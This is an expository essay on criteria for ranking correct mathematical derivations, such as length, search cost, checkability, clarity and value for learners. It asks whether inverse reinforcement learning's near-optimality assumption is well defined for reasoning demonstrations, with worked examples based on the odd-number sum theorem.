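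But the text of a derivation usually does not record how much effort it took to find. Suppose the problem is to show that 8051 is not prime. The solution "8051 = 83 × 97" is complete. One student might have found it by trying the primes in order, with 22 failed divisions before reaching 83. Another might have noticed that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which factors at once into (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Both hand in the same line, so an observer who sees only that line cannot tell whether the search was short.

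The effort of finding a derivation also depends on the searcher as well as the derivation. A student who has seen many differences of squares finds the quick route more often, so p is higher for that student. For hard problems, a short derivation can exist without any fast way to find it. Resolution is a simple proof system that shows a set of conditions to be contradictory by repeatedly combining pairs of them. Atserias and Müller (2019) proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that it is NP-hard to find a Resolution proof at most polynomially longer than a shortest one. This is a generous target, since a limit of the square of the minimum length, for example, would allow a million steps where 1,000 would do. De Rezende, Göös and colleagues (2021) extended the result to three systems that reason with polynomials in *Automating algebraic proof systems is NP-hard*. These are again worst-case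 results, but they show that being short and being easy to find are separate criteria.

### The cost of checking a derivation

A derivation is optimal for checking if it takes the least work to verify. Being checkable is close to what makes a text a proof. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* follows Cook and Reckhow in defining a propositional proof system as an algorithm that receives a formula and a candidate proof and decides in polynomial time whether to accept. A formula is a logical truth exactly when the algorithm accepts some candidate proof of it. The definition doesn't limit the length of the proof, so a very long proof can still take a very long time to check, even though checking is quick relative to the length of the text.

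The factorisation of 8051 is very easy to check, because it requires only one multiplication. A proof that lists all 22 failed divisions takes longer to check, although it records the work more faithfully.

Spelling out each inference helps a program such as Lean check a derivation, because it then has less to search for, but a human reader may lose the argument among hundreds of trivial lines. Greiffenhagen studied how mathematicians check one another's papers, using 95 interviews with journal editors and a collection of more than 100 referee reports and other correspondence. The two key considerations for referees were correctness and the significance of the result. He describes checking a proof in peer review as only one form of reading mathematics, so a text that suits a referee may not suit a student. The computer-assisted argument in Weber and Czocher's study shows that a proof a machine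 can easily check does not persuade every mathematician.

### What mathematicians find clear

Many people prefer one correct proof to another because it makes clear why the result is true. By this criterion, the best derivation is the one that explains most. The philosopher Mark Steiner, for example, held that the usual induction for 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 proves the formula without explaining it. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, point out that Steiner supported such verdicts only with his own judgement and an appeal to the reader's. Clarity's usefulness as a reward depends on whether other people share these judgements, which several groups have tested.

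An earlier survey, *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. Each rated how accurately 80 adjectives, such as "elegant", "dense" and "useful", described it on a five-point scale. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, found five groups that together accounted for 44.7% of the variation. One consisted mostly of words like "careless" and "crude" that hardly anyone applied to their chosen proof, so Inglis and Aberdein set it aside. They called the other four groups aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

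The four dimensions were nearly independent, so a proof's position on one does little to predict its position on another. The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.078, not significantly different from zero, although many famous mathematicians have equated the two. "Enlightening" correlated more strongly with "beautiful", at 0.57. "Explanatory" did not belong strongly to any one dimension. Mathematicians tended to use it for proofs they also found useful, precise and not intricate.

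If the quality of a proof has four independent dimensions, then ranking proofs overall requires weights, and the ratings do not supply them. The survey is also limited because its participants were volunteers, more than half of them doctoral students. Each participant rated a different proof, so the results show how the adjectives correlate but not whether two mathematicians would agree about the same proof.

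*Diversity in Proof Appraisal* supplied that test by asking 112 mathematicians to rate a single proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, which states that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof considers every pair made up of a line through at least two of the points and a point not on it, and picks the pair with the smallest distance. If that line contained three of the points, one could construct a closer pair, which is a contradiction. The proof comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection inspired by Paul Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. Its editors called this one "simply the best".

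Most of the mathematicians did not share this enthusiasm. Inglis and Aberdein used four adjectives to score each dimension from 4 to 20, with a midpoint of 12. On the aesthetic scale, 60.4% of the ratings were below the midpoint and 31.5% were above it. The mathematicians fell into three clusters. The 51 people in the largest found the proof attractive, precise, useful and not intricate. Another 25 found it useful but rated it low on the other three dimensions, and the remaining 36 rated it low on all four. Neither research area nor career stage reliably predicted the ratings.

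An observer who inferred a reward from the editors' choice of proof would therefore have learned the taste of a minority. But the mathematicians may have agreed on which of two proofs is better while disagreeing about how good a proof must be to be called "striking".

In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians in Auckland and at Rutgers to compare arguments in pairs rather than give each an absolute rating. The nine arguments, all from Philip Ording's book of 99 variations, were for one small proposition: if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x = 1 or x = 4. For each pair, the mathematicians chose the argument that better explained why the proposition holds. Each made 20 choices, for a total of 760.

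Mejía Ramos and colleagues turned the choices into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the arguments' scores as rewards and a rationality parameter of 1. The study thus inferred a reward from choices, with the advantage that the judges chose by one stated quality from options the researchers had fixed.

The judges agreed closely. Mejía Ramos and colleagues repeatedly split them into two random halves and calculated scores from each half, and the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.947. A conventional prose argument that factorises the equation scored highest, at 1.52, followed by a one-line factorisation at 1.23. A visual argument scored −1.97, and a computer calculation that finds solutions very near 1 and 4 scored lowest, at −2.70.

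Under the model, a judge would prefer the prose argument to the computer calculation almost 99% of the time, but to the one-line version only 57% of the time. Judges therefore agree much more about which arguments explain badly than about which explains best. Including such different arguments probably also raised the correlation, since agreement on a few obvious extremes makes rankings look more alike.

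The prose argument and a two-column version use the same factorisation and differ only in layout and level of detail. The two-column version, which is more detailed, scored −0.18. This was 1.7 below the prose, so under the model judges would prefer the prose about 85% of the time. Presentation made this difference even though Mejía Ramos and colleagues had told the judges to ignore how a particular audience might receive the arguments. A reward for explanation must therefore take account of presentation as well as the choice of method.

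Relative judgements of beauty show a similar pattern. Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, had 31 British mathematicians compare eight proofs in pairs, and the agreement between random halves of the group was 0.643. Five of the eight proofs came from *Proofs from the Book*. Agreement was slightly higher for equations, at 0.721 among British mathematicians and 0.722 among Chinese mathematicians, and the two groups' scores correlated at 0.846. Shorter equations tended to score higher, at least among the British participants. This result fits the old association of beauty with simplicity better than the survey of adjectives does.

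Sa and colleagues suggest that comparing proofs reveals agreement that was hidden when mathematicians rated them on absolute scales. This is plausible, but the studies also used different proofs and asked about different qualities. *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* did not include "explanatory" among its 20 adjectives, and nobody in these studies compared the Sylvester–Gallai proof with other proofs of the same theorem. The evidence so far suggests that mathematicians can rank derivations for clarity with some consistency when the differences are large, but they may well not agree on a single best one.

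A feeling of clarity doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) asked undergraduates to rate the aesthetics of a proof and then assessed their understanding of it. The ratings were moderately associated with the students' own reports of how well they understood, but had almost no association with two measures based on performance. The study was about beauty, but it is a reason to be careful with any criterion that relies on readers' impressions.

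### What helps a learner most

Someone who collects derivations to train a model could judge them by their effect on the learner. By this standard, the best derivation is the one whose study most improves the learner's later work. This is close to why people collect demonstrations. It also makes a derivation's value depend on the particular learner, the problems that learner will face, and the rest of the training set.

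A trainer teaching the factorisation of 8051 can show only "8051 = 83 × 97", or can include the failed divisions so that the learner sees how to search. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi, Lee and colleagues compared these two kinds of training on the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained one small language model on optimal paths, which contain only the steps that lead to the target, and another on written records of search programs, including dead ends and backtracking. Although many of these records never reached the target, the model trained on them solved about 51% of new problems, compared with about 26% for the model trained on optimal paths, so the shortest derivations were not the best training data.

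Large models now routinely write long reasoning that includes backtracking, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. Later work has also limited its conclusion. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared models that search in writing with models that make several attempts at a direct solution, using the same total computation. Direct solutions did better on Countdown, and written search did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues found that training on fixed search records can lock a model into a poor search strategy.

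The size of the learner matters too, because the same derivation can be a good demonstration for a large model and a poor one for a small model. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) do not consistently benefit from long reasoning and often learn more from shorter, simpler derivations.

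Even an incorrect derivation can be useful for training. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a model trained on long derivations with wrong final answers was only 3.2% less accurate than one trained on correct derivations. Shuffling or deleting the steps reduced accuracy much more. The model seems to have learned mainly how to organise long reasoning, which an incorrect derivation can still illustrate. But this model was already capable and had learned a lot of mathematics, so the result may well not hold for a model without that background.

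### Rewriting proofs to a chosen metric

Software that improves existing proofs needs an explicit criterion for what counts as better. *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite formal proofs in Lean according to a metric the user supplies, and Lean checks that the proofs remain valid. The length metric counts the commands in a proof, while the readability metric favours proofs that state their intermediate claims explicitly. These goals can conflict, because stating intermediate claims makes a proof longer. ImProver has no general notion of a better proof, so the user has to decide between them by choosing a metric.

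*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to shorten Lean proofs written by other AI systems, without human examples of good shortening. The model reduced proof length by 87% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and by 57% on PutnamBench, a set based on a harder university competition. The shortened proofs were also faster for Lean to check, and other models learned more from them. Shortening thus improved the proofs on three of the criteria at once, presumably because the originals contained so much material that served no purpose. This is less likely with a proof that is already concise, since further cuts begin to remove steps that a checker or a reader needs.

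### The three odd-number proofs compared

The table ranks induction, telescoping and pairing under each criterion. For several criteria, the order depends on the conditions. The ranks come from examining the three arguments, not from experiments.

| Criterion | Condition | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | All tie | All tie | All tie |
| Shortest | Cancelling neighbouring terms counts as one step | Telescoping | Induction | Pairing |
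| Shortest | Every step goes back to the axioms | Induction | Telescoping | Pairing |
| Cheapest to find | The solver already knows the answer n² | Induction | Telescoping | Pairing |
| Cheapest to find | The solver does not know the answer | Pairing | Telescoping | Induction |
| Easiest to check | A program does the checking | Induction | Telescoping | Pairing |
| Clearest | The reader wants to see where n² comes from | Pairing | Telescoping | Induction |
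| Best for a learner | The next problem is to find 2 + 5 + 8 + … + (3n − 1) | Pairing | Telescoping | Induction |
| Best for a learner | The next problem is to find 1/(1·2) + … + 1/(n(n + 1)) | Telescoping | Induction | Pairing |
| Best for a learner | The next problem is to show that 5 divides 6ⁿ − 1 | Induction | Telescoping | Pairing |

Most of the reversals have simple causes. Induction verifies a formula the writer already has, so it is convenient when the answer is known but little help in finding it. Telescoping and pairing look short because the reader accepts without proof that terms cancel or that reversing a list doesn't change its sum. A proof from the axioms has to establish these facts, normally by induction, and a program has to check them.

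The ranks for clarity are the most open to dispute. They follow Steiner in placing induction last, but a reader who thinks of n² as a growing square may find telescoping clearer than pairing. The ranks for a learner depend on the next problem. Pairing immediately gives the sum 2 + 5 + 8 + … + (3n − 1) as n(3n + 1)/2, because each column adds up to 3n + 1. It does not help with the fractions, where the first and last terms have a different sum from the second and second-to-last.

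Not every correct derivation is a reasonable candidate for the best, even though each of the three proofs comes first somewhere in the table. A derivation is *dominated* if another one does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose a writer checks the odd-number theorem for each n from 1 to 100 and then gives the usual inductive step. The proof is valid, but it is longer than the ordinary induction, takes more work to write and to check, and is neither clearer nor more instructive. If the writer omits the inductive step and asserts the theorem from the hundred cases alone, the argument is also invalid. For a writer who knows induction, the ordinary proof is then better on all six criteria.

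An observer can recognise such derivations as poor without deciding how to weigh brevity against clarity. *ProofOptimizer* achieved large reductions in proof length, which suggests that such derivations are common, at least among machine-written proofs. Discarding them still leaves induction, telescoping and pairing. A writer who gives the telescoping proof may have wanted a short text, may have been preparing students for sums of fractions, or may simply have thought of telescoping first.

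## Is near-optimality defined for reasoning demonstrations?

A writer who gives the telescoping proof of the odd-number theorem has written a correct proof, and by some criteria the best of the three. To call that writer near-optimal, an observer must put some reward into the near-optimality inequality. The following argument concludes that reasoning tasks do not provide a reward that can do this job for correct derivations:

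1. Near-optimality is relative to a reward and to the scale of that reward.
2. The only reward that the task itself supplies is correctness.
3. Under that reward, all correct derivations are exactly optimal.
4. A reward that ranks correct derivations needs a further criterion, and the criteria conflict.
5. So near-optimality cannot guide the choice among correct derivations until someone chooses a criterion.

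### Dependence on the reward and its scale

The reward appears on both sides of the inequality, so the first premise is true by definition. Suppose a student proves 100 theorems correctly, 40 by telescoping and 60 by induction, and that telescoping would have worked for all of them. If the reward depends only on correctness, the student's average reward is 1, the maximum, and the gap is zero. If the reward is given only for correct proofs that telescope, the same proofs have an average reward of 0.4 and the gap is 0.6.

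Some changes to the reward don't affect the gap. Adding a constant to the reward of every derivation, for example, raises both sides equally. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* characterised the rewards that make a given policy optimal, and *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes a large family of changes that preserve the optimal policy. Each change uses a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds to each step's reward the value of Φ after the step minus its value before. (With a discount, the value after the step is multiplied by the discount factor.) In an undiscounted derivation, the added terms cancel like neighbouring squares in the telescoping proof. If Φ is zero for finished texts, every derivation of a given problem therefore gains or loses the same amount, and an observer can't tell from optimal behaviour whether a student values the clever opening step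 or only the finished proof.

Rescaling the reward does change the gap, as the perverse reward showed. Joshi and colleagues fix the scale by confining rewards to the range from 0 to 1, but the gap still depends on how the designer divides that range among criteria. If correctness is worth 0.9 and clarity 0.1, a writer whose proofs are all correct but unclear is 0.1 below the best attainable reward. If each is worth 0.5, the same writer is 0.5 below it.

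### Norms that experts share

The exercise "prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n²" specifies what to prove but not the proof's length or method. A student who writes only "this follows by induction" is right, but few examiners would give full marks, because they expect more than a true statement. Joshi and colleagues allow for this by using "correct" to mean complete and deserving full credit, not merely logically true.

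Norms of completeness affect which derivations are acceptable, but they don't rank the acceptable ones. Once a proof has earned full credit, a longer and more detailed one cannot earn more. Examiners may disagree about where the pass mark is, as the mathematicians who judged the calculus proof did, but that uncertainty doesn't create a ranking among the proofs that pass.

Norms of clarity are a more serious objection, because clarity comes in degrees. But the mathematicians who compared nine arguments for one proposition agreed much more about which explained it badly than about which explained it best. Their agreement would justify a lower reward for the worst arguments, but it is weak support for ranking the best ones. The second premise should therefore be that a task, together with the conventions of the people who set it, supplies a threshold of acceptability that may include a minimum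 of clarity.

A few tasks include a criterion for ranking correct solutions. An exercise may ask for the shortest program, and a user of ImProver chooses a metric before the model rewrites a proof. Near-optimality is well defined in these cases because someone specified the criterion. People who train language models also add criteria. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rewards with extra terms for response length, format, style, grammar and readability. These terms reflect the designer's preferences. Another designer could choose different terms for the same problems, and nothing in the problems would determine which choice was right.

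### Equal reward for all correct derivations

Joshi and colleagues define an optimal demonstrator as one whose expected reward is the highest attainable. They note that this is equivalent to requiring that, for practically every problem, each answer the demonstrator might give has the highest available reward. Under the correctness-only reward, if every problem has a correct derivation, a demonstrator is optimal exactly when all of their derivations are correct, regardless of how often they use each one.

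This leaves many optimal demonstrators. Suppose a problem has three correct derivations, and consider only demonstrators who choose one or more of them and use those equally often. There are 2³ − 1 = 7 possible choices. For ten such problems there are 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 282 million, and allowing unequal frequencies makes the number infinite. The near-optimality assumption with ε = 0 does not distinguish among these demonstrators.

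A positive margin doesn't help to separate correct derivations. Without a discount, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, so "within 0.05 of optimal" means "correct at least 95% of the time" if every problem can be solved within the length limit. If one problem in ten can't be, the best attainable reward is 0.9, and the demonstrator needs to be correct on only 85% of all problems. The margin doesn't restrict how the correct derivations are written in either case. A demonstrator who adds ten pages of true but irrelevant remarks to every proof is as near to optimal as one who writes concisely.

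### Breaking ties with a discount

The third premise fails if later rewards count for less. Suppose each step multiplies the reward for a correct derivation by 0.99. A derivation of 20 steps then earns 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 and one of 60 steps earns 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.547. With no discount both earn 1. If 20 steps is the shortest possible, a demonstrator with a margin of 0.05 can use at most 26. (Some authors leave the first step undiscounted, which lowers each exponent by one and changes little.)

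A small penalty per step has a similar effect. If the penalty is 0.005, the two derivations receive 0.90 and 0.70. Either way, the reward is still for correct answers, but the two correct derivations no longer tie.

Discounting makes the ranking depend on what counts as a step. With a discount of 0.99, a 20-step proof earns 0.818 and a 30-step proof earns 0.740, so the first ranks higher. Suppose the writer of the first proof splits every step in two by giving each calculation its own line, without changing the mathematics. That proof now has 40 steps and earns 0.669, so the second ranks higher.

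A designer could try to settle this by counting tokens. The count depends on notation, language and the model's vocabulary, so writing "(k + 1)²" instead of "the square of k plus one" can change the reward. It also depends on which tokens the designer includes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) discounts the reasoning tokens but not those needed for formatting and presenting the final answer. This is sensible, but the mathematical problem doesn't determine that choice either.

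The designer must also choose the strength of the discount. Ayoub and colleagues have a good argument that the exact value need not matter. Let γ be the discount factor, p the probability that a policy reaches a correct answer, and L the average number of steps when it does. For γ close to 1, and with their convention of an undiscounted first step, the expected reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

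As γ approaches 1, the term containing L shrinks and differences in p decide the ranking, so length matters only between equally accurate policies. A policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1 is called *Blackwell optimal*. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, when the only reward is for a correct final answer, every such policy has the highest attainable accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful derivations on average. Accuracy therefore takes priority over length, without anyone having to decide how much accuracy a saved step is worth.

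But a discount this mild makes near-optimality almost useless for comparing correct derivations. With γ = 0.9999, a 20-step derivation earns 0.998 and a 60-step one earns 0.994, a difference of 0.004, so both fall within a margin of 0.05. The discount still identifies a best derivation, but nearly all the others also count as near-optimal. To exclude the longer derivation, the designer must either shrink the margin below 0.004 or strengthen the discount.

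A stronger discount can favor shorter derivations that are less often correct. Suppose a learner can either write 60 steps and always be correct, or write 20 steps and be correct 70% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is about 0.547 for 60 steps and 0.7 × 0.818 ≈ 0.573 for 20. A learner that could produce any text would always write the correct 20-step derivation, but real learners have a limited range of policies.

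This problem has occurred in training experiments. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), performance fell when the discount factor on the correctness reward was too low, and the model quickly gave up on approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. Per-step penalties have a different drawback. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may end its answer early to avoid accumulating them. For example, if the penalty is 0.02 per step, a correct derivation of 60 steps earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is worse than stopping at once with no answer.

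Discounting can still be useful. Ayoub and colleagues used it to shorten a model's answers substantially on several sets of mathematics problems while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training. Shorter answers are cheaper and faster to produce, so a company that runs such a model has good reason to prefer them. But that reason comes from the cost of computing and varies with the user. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training with a range of discount rates, each paired with its own instruction, from "Work as quickly as possible" to "Take as much time as needed".

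So a discount breaks the tie by adding a preference for shorter derivations. A designer who adds a discount supplies the further criterion that the fourth premise requires.

### Derivations that are worse on every criterion

The six criteria for a good derivation rank the three odd-number proofs differently, so a designer who wants to use several criteria has to combine them. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, designers typically do this with fixed weights. Suppose telescoping scores 1 for brevity and 0.5 for clarity, while pairing scores 0.3 and 1. With equal weights, telescoping scores higher overall, 1.5 to 1.3. If clarity counts double, pairing scores higher, 2.3 to 2. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of any two proofs when each scores higher than the other on one criterion.

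The conflict has limits, because some derivations score worse than another under any weights. The argument that asserts the odd-number theorem from a hundred checked cases alone might score at least 0.1 less than the ordinary induction on every criterion. Its weighted total would then also be at least 0.1 less for any non-negative weights that add up to 1. An observer could therefore say that this argument falls short of the best by at least 0.1 without choosing between brevity and clarity.

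This also holds, in a weaker form, for correct derivations. The proof that checks a hundred cases before a valid inductive step never has a higher total than the ordinary induction, and its total is lower if brevity or ease of checking has any weight. The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that no correct derivation is better than another. An observer who assumes only that demonstrators avoid such dominated derivations is making a meaningful assumption that people with different tastes could accept.

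Avoiding dominated derivations is a much weaker requirement than near-optimality, and which derivations it rules out depends on the criteria. For example, a proof that works through a hundred cases may reassure a reader who distrusts general arguments. If reassurance is one of the criteria, a shorter general proof no longer dominates the longer one.

A demonstrator who balances several criteria also may not be maximising a weighted sum of them. Suppose one proof scores 1 for brevity and 0 for clarity, another scores 0 for brevity and 1 for clarity, and a compromise scores 0.4 on both. Neither of the first two beats the compromise on both criteria, so it is not dominated. But with weights that add up to 1, the compromise always totals 0.4, while at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more. A demonstrator who consistently chose the compromise would look suboptimal under every weighting, even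 though the choice may be reasonable. Reinforcement learning has methods for handling several objectives without fixed weights, but the survey describes their use in training language models as largely unexplored.

### Optimal for some unknown reward

A defender of inverse reinforcement learning could accept all this and still reject the conclusion, arguing that the observer doesn't have to choose a criterion because the demonstrator already has one. On this view, the observer only has to assume that the demonstrator is near-optimal for *some* reward and infer that reward from the derivations. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes the field as the study of recovering a reward for which an observed expert is near-optimal.

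The difficulty is that every demonstrator is optimal for some reward, the familiar example being the zero reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who can experiment by watching the same agent in a series of environments, and points out that no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, such as zero. A teacher could give a student new problems, forbid proof by induction or impose a time limit, and everything the student did would still be optimal under the zero reward.

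Excluding constant rewards is not enough. Take any collection of problems with one text for each, and define a reward as follows:

R(x,y) = 1 if y is the text that the demonstrator wrote for x, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a reward gives 1 to the text the demonstrator writes for each problem and 0 to any other text. The demonstrator's policy is then the only optimal one, even if the texts are bad. For example, if a student's whole proof of the odd-number theorem is "True, because squares are neat", that sentence is the unique best answer under this reward. The claim that a demonstrator is near-optimal for some reward is therefore true of every demonstrator.

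Some decision problems don't allow this. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identifies cases in which a policy is optimal for some nonzero reward, but no reward makes it strictly better than all the alternatives. In the tree of texts, however, each finished text is a separate leaf, so a reward can single out any one of them.

Joshi and colleagues use a similar reward constructively. It gives 1 to every answer the demonstrator might produce and 0 to the rest. They prove that if the demonstrator is optimal under the true, unknown reward, any policy within ε of the maximum under this artificial reward is also within ε of the maximum under the true one. The artificial reward is therefore a safe target for a program that only has to perform as well as the demonstrator. But it fails as an account of good reasoning, because it gives 0 to a correct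 proof by induction if the demonstrator would always have used a telescoping sum.

One proposed way to avoid uninformative rewards is to choose, from all the rewards that fit, a reward that maximises the difference between the expert's expected reward and that of a deliberately poor policy, such as random choice (*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, 2024). This eliminates the zero reward, for which the difference is zero, but does not by itself eliminate the reward for the demonstrator's own texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, that reward gives the demonstrator 1 and a random typist practically 0, which is about the largest difference possible.

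A different remedy is to change the definition of optimal. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) adds a *regulariser*, a term that depends on the policy's probabilities and not only on the rewards it collects. A common choice is a bonus for entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. With this bonus, a constant reward makes only the even spread optimal, instead of every policy.

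This gets rid of constant rewards but not of the underlying problem. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a lemma about objectives with an entropy bonus. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and assign any values to the states, with zero at the end. Exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and gives the states those values. If all the values are zero and the bonus has a weight of 1, the reward for a step is the logarithm of its probability:

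r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

The lemma covers ordinary language models because they assign every token a nonzero probability before any tokens are filtered out. If a model begins 99% of its proofs with "Clearly", there is a reward under which beginning exactly 99% of them that way is optimal.

The near-optimality assumption has content only when the possible rewards are limited. Suppose the observer allows only two, one for correct proofs and one for correct proofs that use telescoping. A single correct proof by induction is then strong evidence against the second reward, provided that telescoping would have worked. Joshi and colleagues generalize this approach by assuming that the true reward belongs to a known, finite class. Demonstrations can help decide between a few candidate rewards, so no one has to choose a single criterion in advance. But someone must still list the candidates, and the list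 must not be so broad that it includes a reward tailored to each text.

### Three definitions in use

Three papers on learning from demonstrations give "optimal" three different meanings. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the expert as "approximately optimal under a latent reasoning reward", where "latent" means that nobody observes the reward. The paper doesn't specify how close to optimal the expert is or how to measure that closeness, so no set of expert derivations could contradict the assumption. The assumption motivates a method that trains a classifier to tell good derivations from bad ones and uses the classifier's scores as rewards.

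Later choices determine what the learned reward measures. Fanconi and colleagues divide a derivation's total score by its number of tokens, so length alone brings no advantage. They also warn that the classifier would learn to recognise style if all expert texts counted as good and all of the model's texts as bad, so they count a model's text as good when its final answer agrees with the expert's. The bad examples are the model's texts with a different answer and expert texts with deliberately inserted errors. Although the definition refers to a hidden reward for reasoning, the examples mostly separate correct texts from incorrect ones.

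Cai and colleagues give an explicit formula. They apply the term "near-optimal" to the policy that results from training on the learned reward, and choose the reward so that this policy is likely to produce the expert's answers. The policy maximises

expected reward − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a fixed *reference policy*, normally the model before this training. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* D_KL measures how far the probabilities of π are from those of π_ref. The β in this formula is the inverse of the rationality parameter, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β), which is the Boltzmann formula weighted by the reference policy.

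Under this objective, correct derivations with equal rewards are no longer equally good choices. Suppose the reference policy proves the odd-number theorem by telescoping 60% of the time and by induction 30% of the time, and gives a wrong proof 10% of the time. For simplicity, treat each as a single text. Let R be the correctness-only reward and β = 0.5. The optimal policy then telescopes about 65.7% of the time, uses induction 32.8% of the time and is wrong 1.5% of the time. The two correct proofs keep their ratio of 2 to 1, which comes entirely from the reference policy.

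The optimal policy scores about 0.955 on the combined objective. A writer who always telescopes scores 0.745, and one who always uses induction scores 0.398. Both are always correct and earn a reward of 1, but the objective subtracts a penalty for differing from the reference policy. The reference model seldom uses induction, so the second writer ends up 0.557 below the optimum. Near-optimality is exactly defined by this standard, but it partly measures resemblance to the reference model.

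The reward in *Escaping the Verifier* also applies only to the answer, not to the reasoning that precedes it. For a problem with a numerical answer, two derivations that reach the same number therefore earn the same reward, however much they differ. Cai and colleagues acknowledge a related ambiguity in poetry writing, where the rewards oscillated during training. They leave open when such oscillation reflects several equally valid styles and when it is just instability.

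Joshi and colleagues give the simplest definition. A demonstrator is optimal if every answer earns the highest available reward. Otherwise, the shortfall is the average difference between that reward and the one they earn. If the reward depends only on correctness and the problems are solvable, the shortfall is the demonstrator's error rate. Joshi and colleagues deliberately ignore differences among correct answers, arguing that any one correct solution earns the marks in a mathematics competition, so a learner doesn't need to reproduce a particular expert's style.

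| | Fanconi and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is optimal | The expert, approximately | The policy trained on the learned reward | A demonstrator whose answers all have the highest reward |
| Under what | A hidden reward for reasoning | Expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy | A reward from a known class |
| Scale or margin | None stated | β sets the reward against the penalty | Rewards from 0 to 1, with the shortfall as a number |
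| Two correct proofs by different methods | Depends on the learned reward | With equal rewards, the reference policy decides how often each appears | Equally good under the correctness-only reward |

Near-optimality is therefore well defined for reasoning demonstrations when they are judged on correctness. "This demonstrator is within 0.05 of optimal" then has a clear meaning, and anyone who can check derivations can test it. For rankings among correct derivations, near-optimality is ill-defined until someone specifies a criterion or a short list of candidates, except where one derivation is dominated. Once that is specified, the claim is definite but may still be hard to verify, as with the length of the shortest proof.

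## How the Boltzmann model reads habit as reward

A teacher whose proofs are all correct is optimal under the correctness-only reward, whichever methods she uses. Her habit of telescoping where induction would also work is then no evidence about her reward. But in the Boltzmann model, options with equal rewards have equal probabilities, so an observer who assumes this model and sees one correct proof more often than another has to conclude that the teacher values it more.

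### From frequencies to rewards

On the token tree, the inference takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the whole reward R(x,y) arrives with the last token and there is no discount. For a Boltzmann-rational writer, every earlier token then satisfies

log π(a|s) = β(V(s′) − V(s))

where V(s) is the value of state s, which combines the rewards of all the texts that could still follow. For the last token, R(x,y) takes the place of V(s′). When we add up these equations along a derivation, the intermediate values cancel and leave

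log P(y|x) = β(R(x,y) − V(x))

The value V(x) depends only on the problem, so comparing two derivations of the same theorem gives the earlier formula for two options:

R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂) = (1/β) × ln(P(y₁|x)/P(y₂|x))

Suppose the teacher proves the odd-number theorem to 100 classes, using telescoping in 80, induction in 15 and pairing in 5. For simplicity, each method has a single text. With β = 1, the observer infers that the reward for induction is ln(80/15) ≈ 1.67 lower than for telescoping, and the reward for pairing is ln(80/5) ≈ 2.77 lower. All three proofs are correct, so the true gaps under the correctness-only reward are zero.

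| Proof | Share of classes | Correctness-only reward | Inferred reward relative to telescoping, β = 1 | Inferred reward relative to telescoping, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescoping | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Induction | 15% | 1 | −1.67 | −0.17 |
| Pairing | 5% | 1 | −2.77 | −0.28 |

The result is the same wherever the texts diverge. If the telescoping and pairing proofs open with the same word, the teacher writes that word with probability 0.85 and then continues with telescoping with probability 0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.941. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.163 and −0.061, sum to −0.223, which is ln 0.80.

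A larger sample would make the observer more confident of the wrong answer. If these three texts are the only options, the correctness-only reward predicts that each appears in a third of the classes, whatever the value of β. The observed counts of 80, 15 and 5 are about 10²¹ times more probable under the inferred reward than under the correctness-only one. An observer choosing between the two would be almost certain that the true reward was wrong. This happens because the model is misspecified. The teacher may telescope simply because she learned that method first, and the model cannot represent that cause.

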